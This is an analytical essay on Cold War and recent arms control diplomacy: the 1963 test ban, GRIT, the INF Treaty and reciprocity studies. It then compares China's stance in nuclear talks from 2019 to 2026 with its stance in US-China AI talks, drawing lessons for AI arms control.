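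Both offers were conciliatory, so tone doesn't explain the difference. Overflights would have revealed more about the Soviet Union, a closed society, than about the United States. This fits a finding from a study of three early attempts at nuclear cooperation. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) concludes that great powers are more likely to cooperate when neither expects the other to gain an advantage from it, when leaders think long-term, and when cheating is hard to hide.

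### Announced steps and the thaw of 1963

The two superpowers first tried to stop nuclear testing without a treaty. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would halt its tests if the United States and Britain did the same. All three rushed through many more tests before the halt began seven months later. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell writes that the problems in the accompanying talks included uncertainty about how to verify a ban, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to outdo the other in public opinion. He advises diplomats to avoid negotiating in public and to resist the temptation to sabotage talks and blame the opponent.

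In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more systematic kind of restraint, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). Under GRIT, a government announces a small conciliatory step, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites its rival to reciprocate in some form. It then takes the step without waiting for a promise. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival doesn't respond, or causes trouble elsewhere, the government continues with small steps for a considerable time before giving up. According to an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, if the strategy failed, the United States could reverse its steps without major harm to its security.

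GRIT avoids some of the difficulties found in the experiments on threats and offers. The rival doesn't have to accept an adversary's draft, and its leader can avoid appearing to obey anyone because the rival chooses its own response. GRIT's weakness is that small, reversible sacrifices are poor evidence of good intentions in Kydd's model of reassurance. Osgood relied on persistence to make up for this, since a government that only wanted a propaganda success would have less reason to continue for months without a reward.

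President John F. Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963 looked like the beginning of such a policy. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union, and he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a test ban that left out underground explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

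The sociologist Amitai Etzioni's article "The Kennedy Experiment" analysed these months as a test of Osgood's approach. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and each side then matched several of the other's gestures. The Belfer Center essay lists reciprocal moves on nuclear testing, production of weapons material, defence budgets and troops in Central Europe. It adds that the exchange continued under President Lyndon Johnson, which Etzioni missed. Etzioni thought the process slowed in the autumn of 1963 because its success had raised public hopes for further agreements too high for the administration's comfort, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching.

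Pharo (2003), in *New knowledge structures or just common ground?*, explains the treaty differently. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, in 1961 and again in August 1962, when its terms were nearly the same as the final treaty's, and the Soviet Union had refused each time. American terms therefore can't explain why Moscow accepted in 1963. Pharo thinks the Soviet Union had probably only just become able to do significant underground testing, so a limited ban would no longer prevent it from catching up. Signing would also win support from neutral countries worried about fallout and help Moscow in its propaganda contest with China after the Sino-Soviet split. He offers this as a hypothesis because nobody had yet studied the Soviet archives on the question.

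Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks when Kennedy announced them in the speech, so the speech can't have been the reason he agreed. It may have affected what he accepted once the talks began. But its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, which could have made both leaders more conciliatory, and of the Soviet quarrel with China, which was at its height that July.

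The warmer tone also did not settle the harder issue of underground tests. An inspection team might have had to search 500 square miles for radioactivity that had spread over as little as 150 square feet. Moscow at times accepted up to three inspections, under its own control. Washington officially wanted at least seven, free of Soviet restrictions, and would not in practice have gone below five or six. Neither government changed its basic position after the missile crisis or the speech, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The episode is good evidence that conciliatory steps are compatible with a quick agreement when the terms require little of either side, but it is no evidence that such steps can make up for a serious conflict over terms.

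### From the missile decision of 1979 to the treaty of 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The threat was conditional, since Moscow could reduce or avoid the deployment by agreeing to limits.

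President Ronald Reagan announced the American position, known as the zero option, on 18 November 1981. The United States would cancel its deployment of missiles it had not yet built if the Soviet Union dismantled all its existing missiles of this type, about 1,100 in total. The historian Lawrence Wittner interviewed officials from the period for Boston Review, and they disagreed about whether the offer was sincere. Thomas Graham, who worked at the American arms control agency, said the administration had designed it to fail so that the deployment could go ahead. Others denied this, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had worried that the Soviets might accept. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, later wrote that she went along with the offer hoping the Soviets would never accept it.

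In March 1983, Reagan's rhetoric was hostile, but his arms control offer had become more flexible. On 8 March he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on 23 March he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against missiles. By that month Secretary of State George Shultz had persuaded him to shelve the zero option and propose equal numbers of missiles on each side. The Soviet news agency accused Reagan of "bellicose lunatic anti-communism". Relations worsened sharply that autumn, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States invaded Grenada, and a NATO exercise simulating nuclear war led some Soviet leaders to fear a real attack. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) describes these events as building on one another.

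| Soviet decision | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| November 1983: leaves the missile talks in Geneva | The first new American missiles are arriving in Western Europe |
| January 1985: agrees to new talks | The deployment continues, Reagan has softened his language, and Konstantin Chernenko leads the Soviet Union |
| January 1986: offers to eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe, as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons | Mikhail Gorbachev is in power and has met Reagan in Geneva |
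| February 1987: stops making a missile treaty depend on limits to SDI | The Reykjavik summit has failed over SDI, and Soviet scientists say that cheap countermeasures could defeat it |

Soviet negotiators stayed in Geneva for more than eight months after the "evil empire" speech and left when the missiles arrived. The insult by itself evidently did not end the talks, though it may have made the deployment look more threatening. In a conciliatory speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan said the United States and the Soviet Union had common interests, above all in avoiding war. The Soviet Union took almost another year to agree to new talks, which opened in March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became leader. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that the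 two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles under the treaty, most of them Soviet.

### Why Moscow agreed

George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked, and some historians, including John Lewis Gaddis, have taken a similar view. The INF Treaty's terms partly support this view, because they were close to the zero option Moscow had once rejected, and even went further. The new American missiles also clearly frightened Soviet leaders. Savranskaya and Blanton quote Gorbachev describing one of the two types, the Pershing II, as "a gun pressed to our temple" in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Without the deployment, the United States would have had much less to trade.

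But until 1985 American pressure seemed to produce resistance. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for more than two decades, wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired". Savranskaya and Blanton agree that Moscow offered nothing new in this period, prepared for a long confrontation and denounced American militarism. Dobrynin, Gorbachev and Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev all denied that American strength had intimidated them. They had an obvious motive to deny it, and the archives of the Soviet General Staff, which might settle the matter, remain closed.

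Some evidence supports the view that the change of tone mattered and was more than propaganda. Jack Matlock, who wrote the January 1984 speech, said he drafted it with what Moscow could accept in mind, and that the administration had recruited him because the president had decided to negotiate. Savranskaya and Blanton describe how, after meeting Reagan, Gorbachev came to see him as someone who represented American voters and was constrained by them, rather than as a spokesman for the arms industry. Vigil, whose dissertation draws on thousands of American, Soviet and European documents, also argues that personal relationships and new ideas played an important part in Gorbachev's decision to make concessions.

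The two leaders did not always understand each other's signals, however. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, Weinberger and the head of the arms control agency called the plan largely propaganda. Reagan disagreed. "Some wanted to tag it as publicity stunt. I said no", he wrote in his diary (quoted in National Security Archive, 2016). But his formal reply took more than five weeks and dealt with only the first part of the plan. Gorbachev concluded that Washington had dismissed it, and he continued to believe this. He kept making concessions anyway, which suggests that he was not simply responding to American warmth.

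*Negotiating Primacy*, a study of the parallel negotiations on long-range weapons, disputes that Washington became cooperative at all. It argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the language of stability to seek cuts in the Soviet weapons that worried them most, while protecting the technologies in which the United States led. Moscow still signed the resulting treaty in 1991. If this is right, a rival may accept a competitive policy when the other state presents it in cooperative terms. But the Soviet Union was close to collapse, and the study does not cover the INF Treaty.

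Wittner gives most of the credit to antinuclear protest, which he thinks changed American policy as well as its rhetoric. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and made its support conditional on a serious effort at arms control. European governments, frightened by demonstrations at home, pressed for real negotiations. When Gorbachev separated the missile treaty from SDI in February 1987, he told the Politburo that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". So even without punishing anyone for an empty threat, the sender's domestic audience can push its own government towards better terms and give the rival a reason to make an offer that the sender would find politically hard to refuse.

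Gorbachev also had his own reasons. He thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy. Soviet planners had doubted for years that anyone could win a nuclear war in Europe. Official doctrine assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that even 50 kilometres a day was impossible on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. Communist Party doctrine kept these findings out of official policy until Gorbachev took over.

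The abolition plan came from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and other General Staff officers, who had a draft nearly ready by the summer of 1985. According to Gorbachev's spokesman, they thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse and expected to gain a propaganda advantage, much as some American officials had with the zero option. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and by adopting it he forced his own military to support deep cuts. Both countries made public offers that some of their own officials hoped the other would reject, and leaders who meant them later turned parts of those offers into a treaty.

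No single explanation covers every Soviet decision. Gorbachev can't explain the January 1985 agreement to resume talks, because he was not yet in charge. The approaching deployment had not brought concessions from his predecessors, so pressure alone can't explain the unequal terms of 1987. The change of leader fits those terms best. The missiles probably gave the two sides something to bargain over, while better relations with Reagan made it easier for Gorbachev to risk accepting unequal cuts. Von Hippel also divides the credit, giving a substantial share to Gorbachev and the rest to Reagan and the protesters who influenced him.

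### Studies that coded behaviour

In a 1976 study of the test ban negotiations of 1962 and 1963, P. Terrence Hopmann and Timothy King coded what American, British and Soviet delegates said in the talks, how their governments behaved towards one another elsewhere, and what each thought of the others. Broadly, they found that the governments tended to respond to one another in kind. This supports the idea that a government's posture outside negotiations affects the bargaining within them, although a shared shock such as the Cuban missile crisis could have affected everything they measured at once.

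Bonham, Sergeev and Parshin studied the same negotiations through Kennedy and Khrushchev's exchanges from 1961 to 1963. They drew cognitive maps, which are diagrams of how a speaker links causes and effects. Kennedy consistently described separate situations connected by causes, while Khrushchev mostly described continuous processes. As agreement approached, Khrushchev sometimes adopted Kennedy's style, and in the final weeks each leader was translating the other's language into his own. Bonham and colleagues inferred that a new shared understanding had made the treaty possible. Pharo objects that such a deep change should have led to progress on inspections, or at least slowed the arms race, but neither happened. The leaders' language may have converged because they were already close to agreement.

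The largest study of this kind is Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, which covers relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades. Its data come from news reports of what each government did or said to another, with each event scored from very hostile to very cooperative. Goldstein and Freeman added the scores up over time and used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each country's behaviour from the recent behaviour of all of them. In its simplest form, for two countries,

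A(t) = b × A(t − 1) + c × B(t − 1).

Here A(t) is how cooperatively country A treats country B in month t, and B(t) is how cooperatively B treats A. The term b measures inertia, governments' tendency to keep doing what they have been doing. The term c measures reciprocity, and a positive value means that A responds to good treatment with good treatment and to bad with bad. The same equation with A and B swapped describes B.

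Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the three powers and concluded that sustained cooperative initiatives could improve relations, though with setbacks. To see why persistence matters, suppose that b is 0.5 and c is 0.2. If A makes a single friendly gesture worth 10, B's response is worth 2 in each of the next two months and then fades. If A keeps its behaviour at 10 every month, B's response climbs towards 4, because inertia adds each month's response to what remains of earlier ones. This is close to Osgood's reason for continuing when the first steps bring little in return.

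Reciprocity also appears outside superpower relations. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* used computer-coded news reports to study 12 pairs of states, and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with a sustained conflict. These results count against the simple deterrence view that a rival exploits friendliness and yields to hostility, at least as a description of average behaviour. But event scores mix trade deals, troop movements and speeches, so a positive c doesn't show that a speech alone would have any effect. The studies also don't measure whether a government that received friendly treatment was more likely to join arms talks.

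### What carries over to AI

The part of the Cold War record most relevant to AI is how rivals judged an advantage. Moscow refused to freeze its inferiority in 1946, and according to Pilat it sought limits on the central strategic weapons only when rough equality was in sight in the late 1960s. Hatz reports a similar argument about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Boudreaux and colleagues think became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. China could likewise object that a limit on training advanced AI would freeze it in an inferior position.

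Parity may also be harder to reach in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Nuclear rivals can therefore each decide that they have enough weapons, but AI rivals might go on fearing that a small lead would grow, so a limit that looks equal when they sign it may not look equal a year later.

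Verification is another large difference between nuclear and AI arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* notes that nuclear arms control has had more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that require verification. The 1963 treaty avoided the verification problem by covering only tests that other countries could detect from outside. Kennedy's promise worked as an opening step because Moscow could also see whether he kept it. By contrast, China could not easily check a president's promise to pause the training of a certain kind of AI model. A policy like GRIT would therefore have to begin with visible acts, such as publishing accident reports or opening a testing site to foreign visitors.

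A state can also conciliate a rival by offering help with safety, but nuclear history suggests limits. In research that Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required specialists to work together closely, because a written description was not enough. This risked exposing secrets, so it required a good deal of trust. Sharing a general principle for testing AI models might be possible while relations are hostile, but helping a rival secure its most advanced systems probably would not be.

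Kennedy could also stop American tests on his own authority because his government controlled every bomb. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to continue regardless of what governments do. Beijing might therefore doubt that an American president could keep a similar promise about AI. Companies can also take steps that their government hasn't chosen, such as releasing a powerful model the week before a summit, and a foreign government may treat these as part of the official posture.

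The public may push less for an AI agreement than it did for nuclear ones. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and fear of fallout helped start the test ban talks in 1958. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the risk of AI accidents harder to grasp. If so, a leader who takes a conciliatory line on AI will have less of the domestic support that helped push Reagan towards a treaty, and a rival will have less reason to aim its offers at American voters.

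## Attempts to bring China into nuclear arms control, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, US administrations have asked China to discuss nuclear weapons, sometimes quietly and sometimes by embarrassing it in public. China has mostly refused. These attempts are the closest comparison with AI arms control talks because China is the invited state in both.

China may have refused talks because of public shaming and unrelated disputes, above all over Taiwan. Or it may have had no interest in limits while its arsenal was far smaller than America's, and cited American behaviour only as a pretext. For most of the period, China both had a much smaller arsenal and was in some dispute with the United States, so a refusal alone seldom favours either explanation. The order of events and the occasions when China agreed to meet are better evidence.

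### The demand for three-way talks

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. *Trilateral arms control initiative* (Wu, 2019) traces the demand for Chinese participation to 10 April 2019, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told senators that the Trump administration wanted to include China in the treaty.

Fu Cong, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, called three-way talks neither realistic nor reasonable. In remarks the ministry published, he said the United States and Russia had "special and primary responsibilities" because they had the largest arsenals. He argued that they should extend New START and then make further large cuts, which would "create conditions" for other nuclear states to join.

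Fu put the American arsenal at about 20 times the size of China's, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2020). That gap is a much stronger argument against a freeze or proportional cuts than against a common ceiling. If one side has 6,000 warheads and the other has 300, a freeze would keep the ratio at 20 to 1. Halving both arsenals would also keep it there, and would leave the weaker side with 150 warheads, some of which might not survive an attack. Inspections would be riskier for the weaker side too, since a small force is safer when its opponent doesn't know exactly where its weapons are. But a common ceiling of 1,550 on all warheads would require deep cuts from the stronger side while letting the weaker one grow fivefold.

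### The empty chairs in Vienna

American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna on 22 June 2020 to discuss a replacement for New START. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, posted a photograph on Twitter of empty seats at the table behind Chinese flags. "China is a no-show," he wrote, and accused Beijing of hiding a "crash nuclear build-up". Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, answered that the Americans had displayed Chinese flags without China's consent, and added, "Wonder how LOW you can go?" China's diplomatic mission in Vienna reposted the picture with the caption "US performance art?" (Murphy 2020). The Russians published their own photographs of the talks, which showed no Chinese flags.

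China had already declined several times before the photograph, so the photograph can't explain its absence. It also didn't visibly change China's terms. The Associated Press (2020) reported that on 8 July Fu told reporters China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to come down to China's level, though he said he knew this would not happen. An analysis in The Diplomat (2020) found nothing materially new in his remarks. China neither softened its condition, as it should have if shaming had worked, nor hardened it, as one might expect if shaming had provoked China. Fu's private view may still have changed.

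American officials then treated Fu's sarcasm as an opening. Billingslea spoke the same day of "positive indications and evolution in the Chinese position" (Sputnik, *US Beginning to See Positive Evolution in China's Position on Arms Control*, 2020). On 9 July the administration publicly welcomed what it called China's apparent openness to talks (The Washington Times, 2020). A day later Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American proposal a political trick that was neither serious nor sincere (Huang, *US 'trilateral negotiations' a 'political trick'*, 2020). By announcing that China had changed its position, Washington had given Beijing a reason to deny it. This did little harm, since Fu had attached a condition he expected nobody to meet, but a state could also deny a real concession if its rival announced it this way.

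According to China Daily (2020), Fu also called the invitation a ploy to give Washington a pretext for leaving New START. A politer invitation would not have removed that suspicion, though extending the treaty without China, as the Biden administration did in early 2021, might have.

Chinese officials sometimes said that American language was doing harm. In another speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the speaker complained that American officials damaged the atmosphere for dialogue by talking about the "three largest nuclear-weapon states" and describing arms control as a battle between democracies and non-democracies. This directly supports the first explanation, although a government that had already decided to refuse would also have reason to make the same complaint. The first phrase is hardly an insult, but it was objectionable because it put China in the same class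 as the United States and Russia, which would weaken China's case for waiting until they had made cuts.

### The consultations of 2023 and their suspension

On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on nuclear arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. China attended even though its arsenal was about one-ninth the size of America's. It had roughly 410 warheads that year and the United States had about 3,708, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that Reuters cited in The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

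This rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, that a much weaker nuclear state won't talk at all, but not the version in which such a state won't accept limits. The Americans used the meeting to ask for more openness about China's arsenal and for steps to reduce the risk of war, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China called the session "consultations". Unlike the Vienna invitation, the meeting involved two parties instead of three, a milder agenda and no photographs of empty chairs. It shows that China would attend under some conditions, but not which of these differences mattered.

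The talks reportedly made little progress. In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to the Inquirer's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*. On 17 July Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said China would "hold off" discussing a second round. He blamed continuing American arms sales to Taiwan, Liang (2024) reports in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. According to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024), he said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and the United States was fully responsible. He said China remained open to communication based on "mutual respect", according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024).

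The timing suggests that China was unwilling to continue the talks before it gave a public reason. This weakens what looks like the best case for the first explanation, in which a Chinese official named an American measure as the cause. Washington had armed Taiwan for decades, so the sales alone cannot explain why China met in November and stopped the following summer. American officials were already waiting for an answer in January, while Lin referred to sales over "the past weeks and months". *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024) reports that Lin spoke only after American officials had told reporters that China was declining a second meeting.

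In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) also suspects other reasons, citing the rest of Lin's statement and the disappointing results of official and unofficial talks between the two countries' experts. Still, repeated US arms sales to Taiwan could have made Beijing less willing to keep talking, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows what it would have done without those sales.

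The two explanations can also both be true. Beijing might be willing to attend a meeting it values only slightly until an arms sale makes attending politically damaging. It would then stay away and truthfully cite the sale. If it valued the meeting much more, it would attend and complain about the sale there. A dispute is therefore most likely to end talks that the offended government did not value much, because it can protest by cancelling them and lose little. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, makes a stronger claim, that Beijing uses both the promise of dialogue and the threat to withdraw from it to extract American concessions. On that view, a dispute over Taiwan also gives Beijing a chance to seek concessions.

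### From the end of New START to Shenzhen

After returning to office, Trump combined harsher nuclear gestures with warmer personal diplomacy. On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea, he announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with China and Russia. Xi still met him, according to The Week's *Trump ends Asia trip with Xi meeting, nuke threat*. Trade dominated the meeting, so Xi's attendance is only weak evidence about arms control.

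In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that the paper called for all five permanent members of the UN Security Council to adopt China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Critics consider such a promise unenforceable. The agreement would be attractive to China, as the weaker side, because it already has the policy and nobody would need to count its warheads.

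New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new one, according to RTVI's *Пекин умолчал о призыве Трампа к переговорам по вооружениям с участием России*. The expiry probably made it easier for China to defend its usual answer that the United States and Russia should disarm first, because neither country had a binding limit on its arsenal any longer.

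Trump raised nuclear arms control at each of his meetings with Xi in 2026. Before the Beijing summit in May, China said it would not discuss the growth of its arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). After the talks, Trump claimed a very good understanding with Xi about denuclearisation but didn't say whether either side had promised anything, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Трамп выступил за денуклеаризацию с участием России, США и Китая* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House included one line in its fact sheet about Trump's call for three-way arms control talks. The Chinese readout didn't mention weapons, RTVI found.

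Three weeks later Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokeswoman, was asked about Trump's denuclearisation remarks and said the United States should first meet its own special responsibility to disarm. Chinese state radio (CRI) reported her reply in *외교부 "미국은 핵 군축에 관한 특별 우선 책임 우선 이행해야"* (2026). Fu had made the same argument six years earlier, when China had about half as many warheads.

The change came in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Xi, Trump and Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains no limits or timetable. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

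Several disputes should have kept Xi from signing if public shaming and unrelated quarrels were decisive:

- In August the United States and other countries publicly accused an unnamed state of testing missiles in the Pacific without the usual warning. Beijing took this as aimed at itself and called it politically motivated, in People's Daily's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).
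- Washington had also accused China of resuming nuclear tests. Officials from the two countries met quietly during the year to discuss the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).
- The Commerce Department had tightened chip controls three days before the summit.
- Taiwan was still in dispute, and Xi warned Trump about it on the day of the declaration.

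Trump opened the three-way meeting by calling the countries "the world's three largest nuclear powers by far", according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Chinese officials had once objected to almost the same phrase, but Xi still agreed to the dialogue. His agreement is the strongest evidence in this record against the first explanation. The second explanation easily accounts for it, because a dialogue without limits does not constrain a growing arsenal.

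Trump's friendlier posture may still have helped in Shenzhen. He praised Xi, hosted him in Washington and then travelled to China for a summit that gave Xi considerable prestige. These gestures may have made Xi more willing to join a modest dialogue, or he may have agreed because it required so little of him.

The Arms Control Association observed that Xi's prepared statement also left out China's old demand for deep American and Russian cuts. Xi may have dropped the demand, or he may have left it out to be polite as host. Trump's account supports the second explanation. That morning he told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his. He said this would be "a hard thing" for him to do.

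### What might show whether China would accept limits

China's conduct over missile tests suggests that the form of a request matters even when the substance is acceptable. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that China voluntarily warned the United States and others before two ballistic missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, but rejected calls to commit to such warnings. Irritation at public demands could explain this, as could a wish to remain free not to give warning next time. China already has a notification agreement with Russia, so it does not object to the principle.

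Proposing a ceiling that China would not reach would better test whether the size of its arsenal explains its refusal to join. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, even if it loaded every launcher it has. If Beijing would not voluntarily promise to stay under that limit, the size of its present arsenal would be a poor explanation. It might want to keep its freedom to build more later, or it might object to being grouped with the United States and Russia and to setting a precedent of accepting limits.

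Freedom to build more warheads matters because the gap between the American and Chinese arsenals is closing. Fu's ratio of 20 to 1 had fallen to roughly 8 to 1 by late 2026, based on Kang's estimates of more than 5,000 American and more than 600 Chinese warheads. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 by 2030, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. A state that is catching up can expect better terms if it waits, so a narrowing gap may delay an agreement until the two sides are nearly equal.

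McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, draws the opposite lesson for AI. He worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under Biden. In his view, Beijing worries more about falling further behind in AI than about terrorists or other non-state actors using dangerous models. He attributes China's scepticism of arms control partly to its lack of an experience like the Cuban missile crisis, and he notes that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. He concludes that Washington should tighten export controls and widen its lead, because China would want limits on American AI if it were falling further behind.

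The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt this proposal. When China was furthest behind, it asked for American cuts and accepted no limits of its own. But a few hundred warheads may be enough to deter an attack, so China could refuse limits and still be secure. A country that is far behind in AI may have no such minimum, and might accept terms that China has refused on nuclear weapons. McGuire also says that China has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, so persuading it to join talks should be easier than it was in Vienna.

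## The record of talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

China has been more willing to meet about AI than about nuclear weapons. It agreed to government talks on AI with the United States in 2023 and sent a delegation the following spring, and by 2026 a vice premier was handling the subject. China has been slower to accept terms than to attend meetings. The two governments usually published separate accounts of what they had agreed, and comparing them is often the best way to tell how far the talks got.

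### San Francisco and Geneva

On 17 October 2023 the Biden administration tightened the chip controls it had introduced a year earlier. Four weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The new controls did not stop China from agreeing to talks. The White House called these "government talks", while in an account from Fudan University in Shanghai the presidents launched a "dialogue mechanism", which sounds more permanent.

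Hours after the summit, a reporter asked Biden whether he still considered Xi a dictator, and Biden said he did. China's foreign ministry called the remark extremely wrong. The insult came too late to affect the agreement to talk, but Beijing could have used it as an excuse to cancel the talks and didn't.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the same day that Biden announced much higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. In their summaries of the talks, the American government raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese government objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Washington brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while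 Beijing brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

On Singer's account, the controls influenced whom China sent to the talks and what it hoped to get, but didn't keep it away. In a stronger version that has circulated secondhand, China refused to discuss safety at all while the controls stood. That is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's recollection that the two sides identified critical areas of risk. Beijing may also have sent diplomats for a less political reason, which is that it still saw AI mainly as a diplomatic subject. Singer writes that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided", which implies that in 2024 it largely was.

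The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office. They had wanted to discuss different things at the first, which gave neither much reason to meet again soon, so the controls were not necessarily the cause.

### One sentence in Lima

The circumstances looked worse by November 2024 because the chip controls were still in force and China had suspended its nuclear consultations with the United States in July. Yet on 16 November, at a summit in Lima, Xi joined Biden in the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published summaries. This is the clearest case in the record of China accepting terms on AI.

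China could accept the sentence more easily than nuclear limits, because the sentence left it free to build warheads and treated the two countries as equals. Timing may also have mattered. Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier, so Biden had little time left to complete a negotiation that had taken more than a year, and Xi could settle a minor matter with a president who would soon leave office.

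On 2 December the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced memory chips and more chip-making equipment to China, and blacklisted about 140 companies. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. Neither government withdrew the statement from Lima. Keeping it was easy, though, because withdrawing it would have meant publicly accepting that a computer might start a nuclear war.

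### Race language and rival plans in 2025

American language about AI became much more competitive after Trump returned to office. In February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In July the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, and China released its own global AI governance plan.

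The United States and China held no formal dialogue on AI in 2025. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for 2026 as the first under the Trump administration. Race language could have deterred China only if the United States had invited it to talks, and China is not known to have refused an invitation in 2025. A desire to win the race could have led the administration both to use that language and to have little interest in proposing talks.

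American chip policy tightened and then loosened during this gap. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed course in July. Later that year Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent cut for the American government. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, China eventually declined to import the H200 in large volumes, preferring to support its own chip companies and rent computing power in other countries. The largest relaxation of the controls therefore came during the longest pause in the AI talks, which is evidence against the view that the controls were the main obstacle.

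### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. On 19 May China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo called the countries the "two leading AI powers", whereas Trump prefers to say that America is well ahead.

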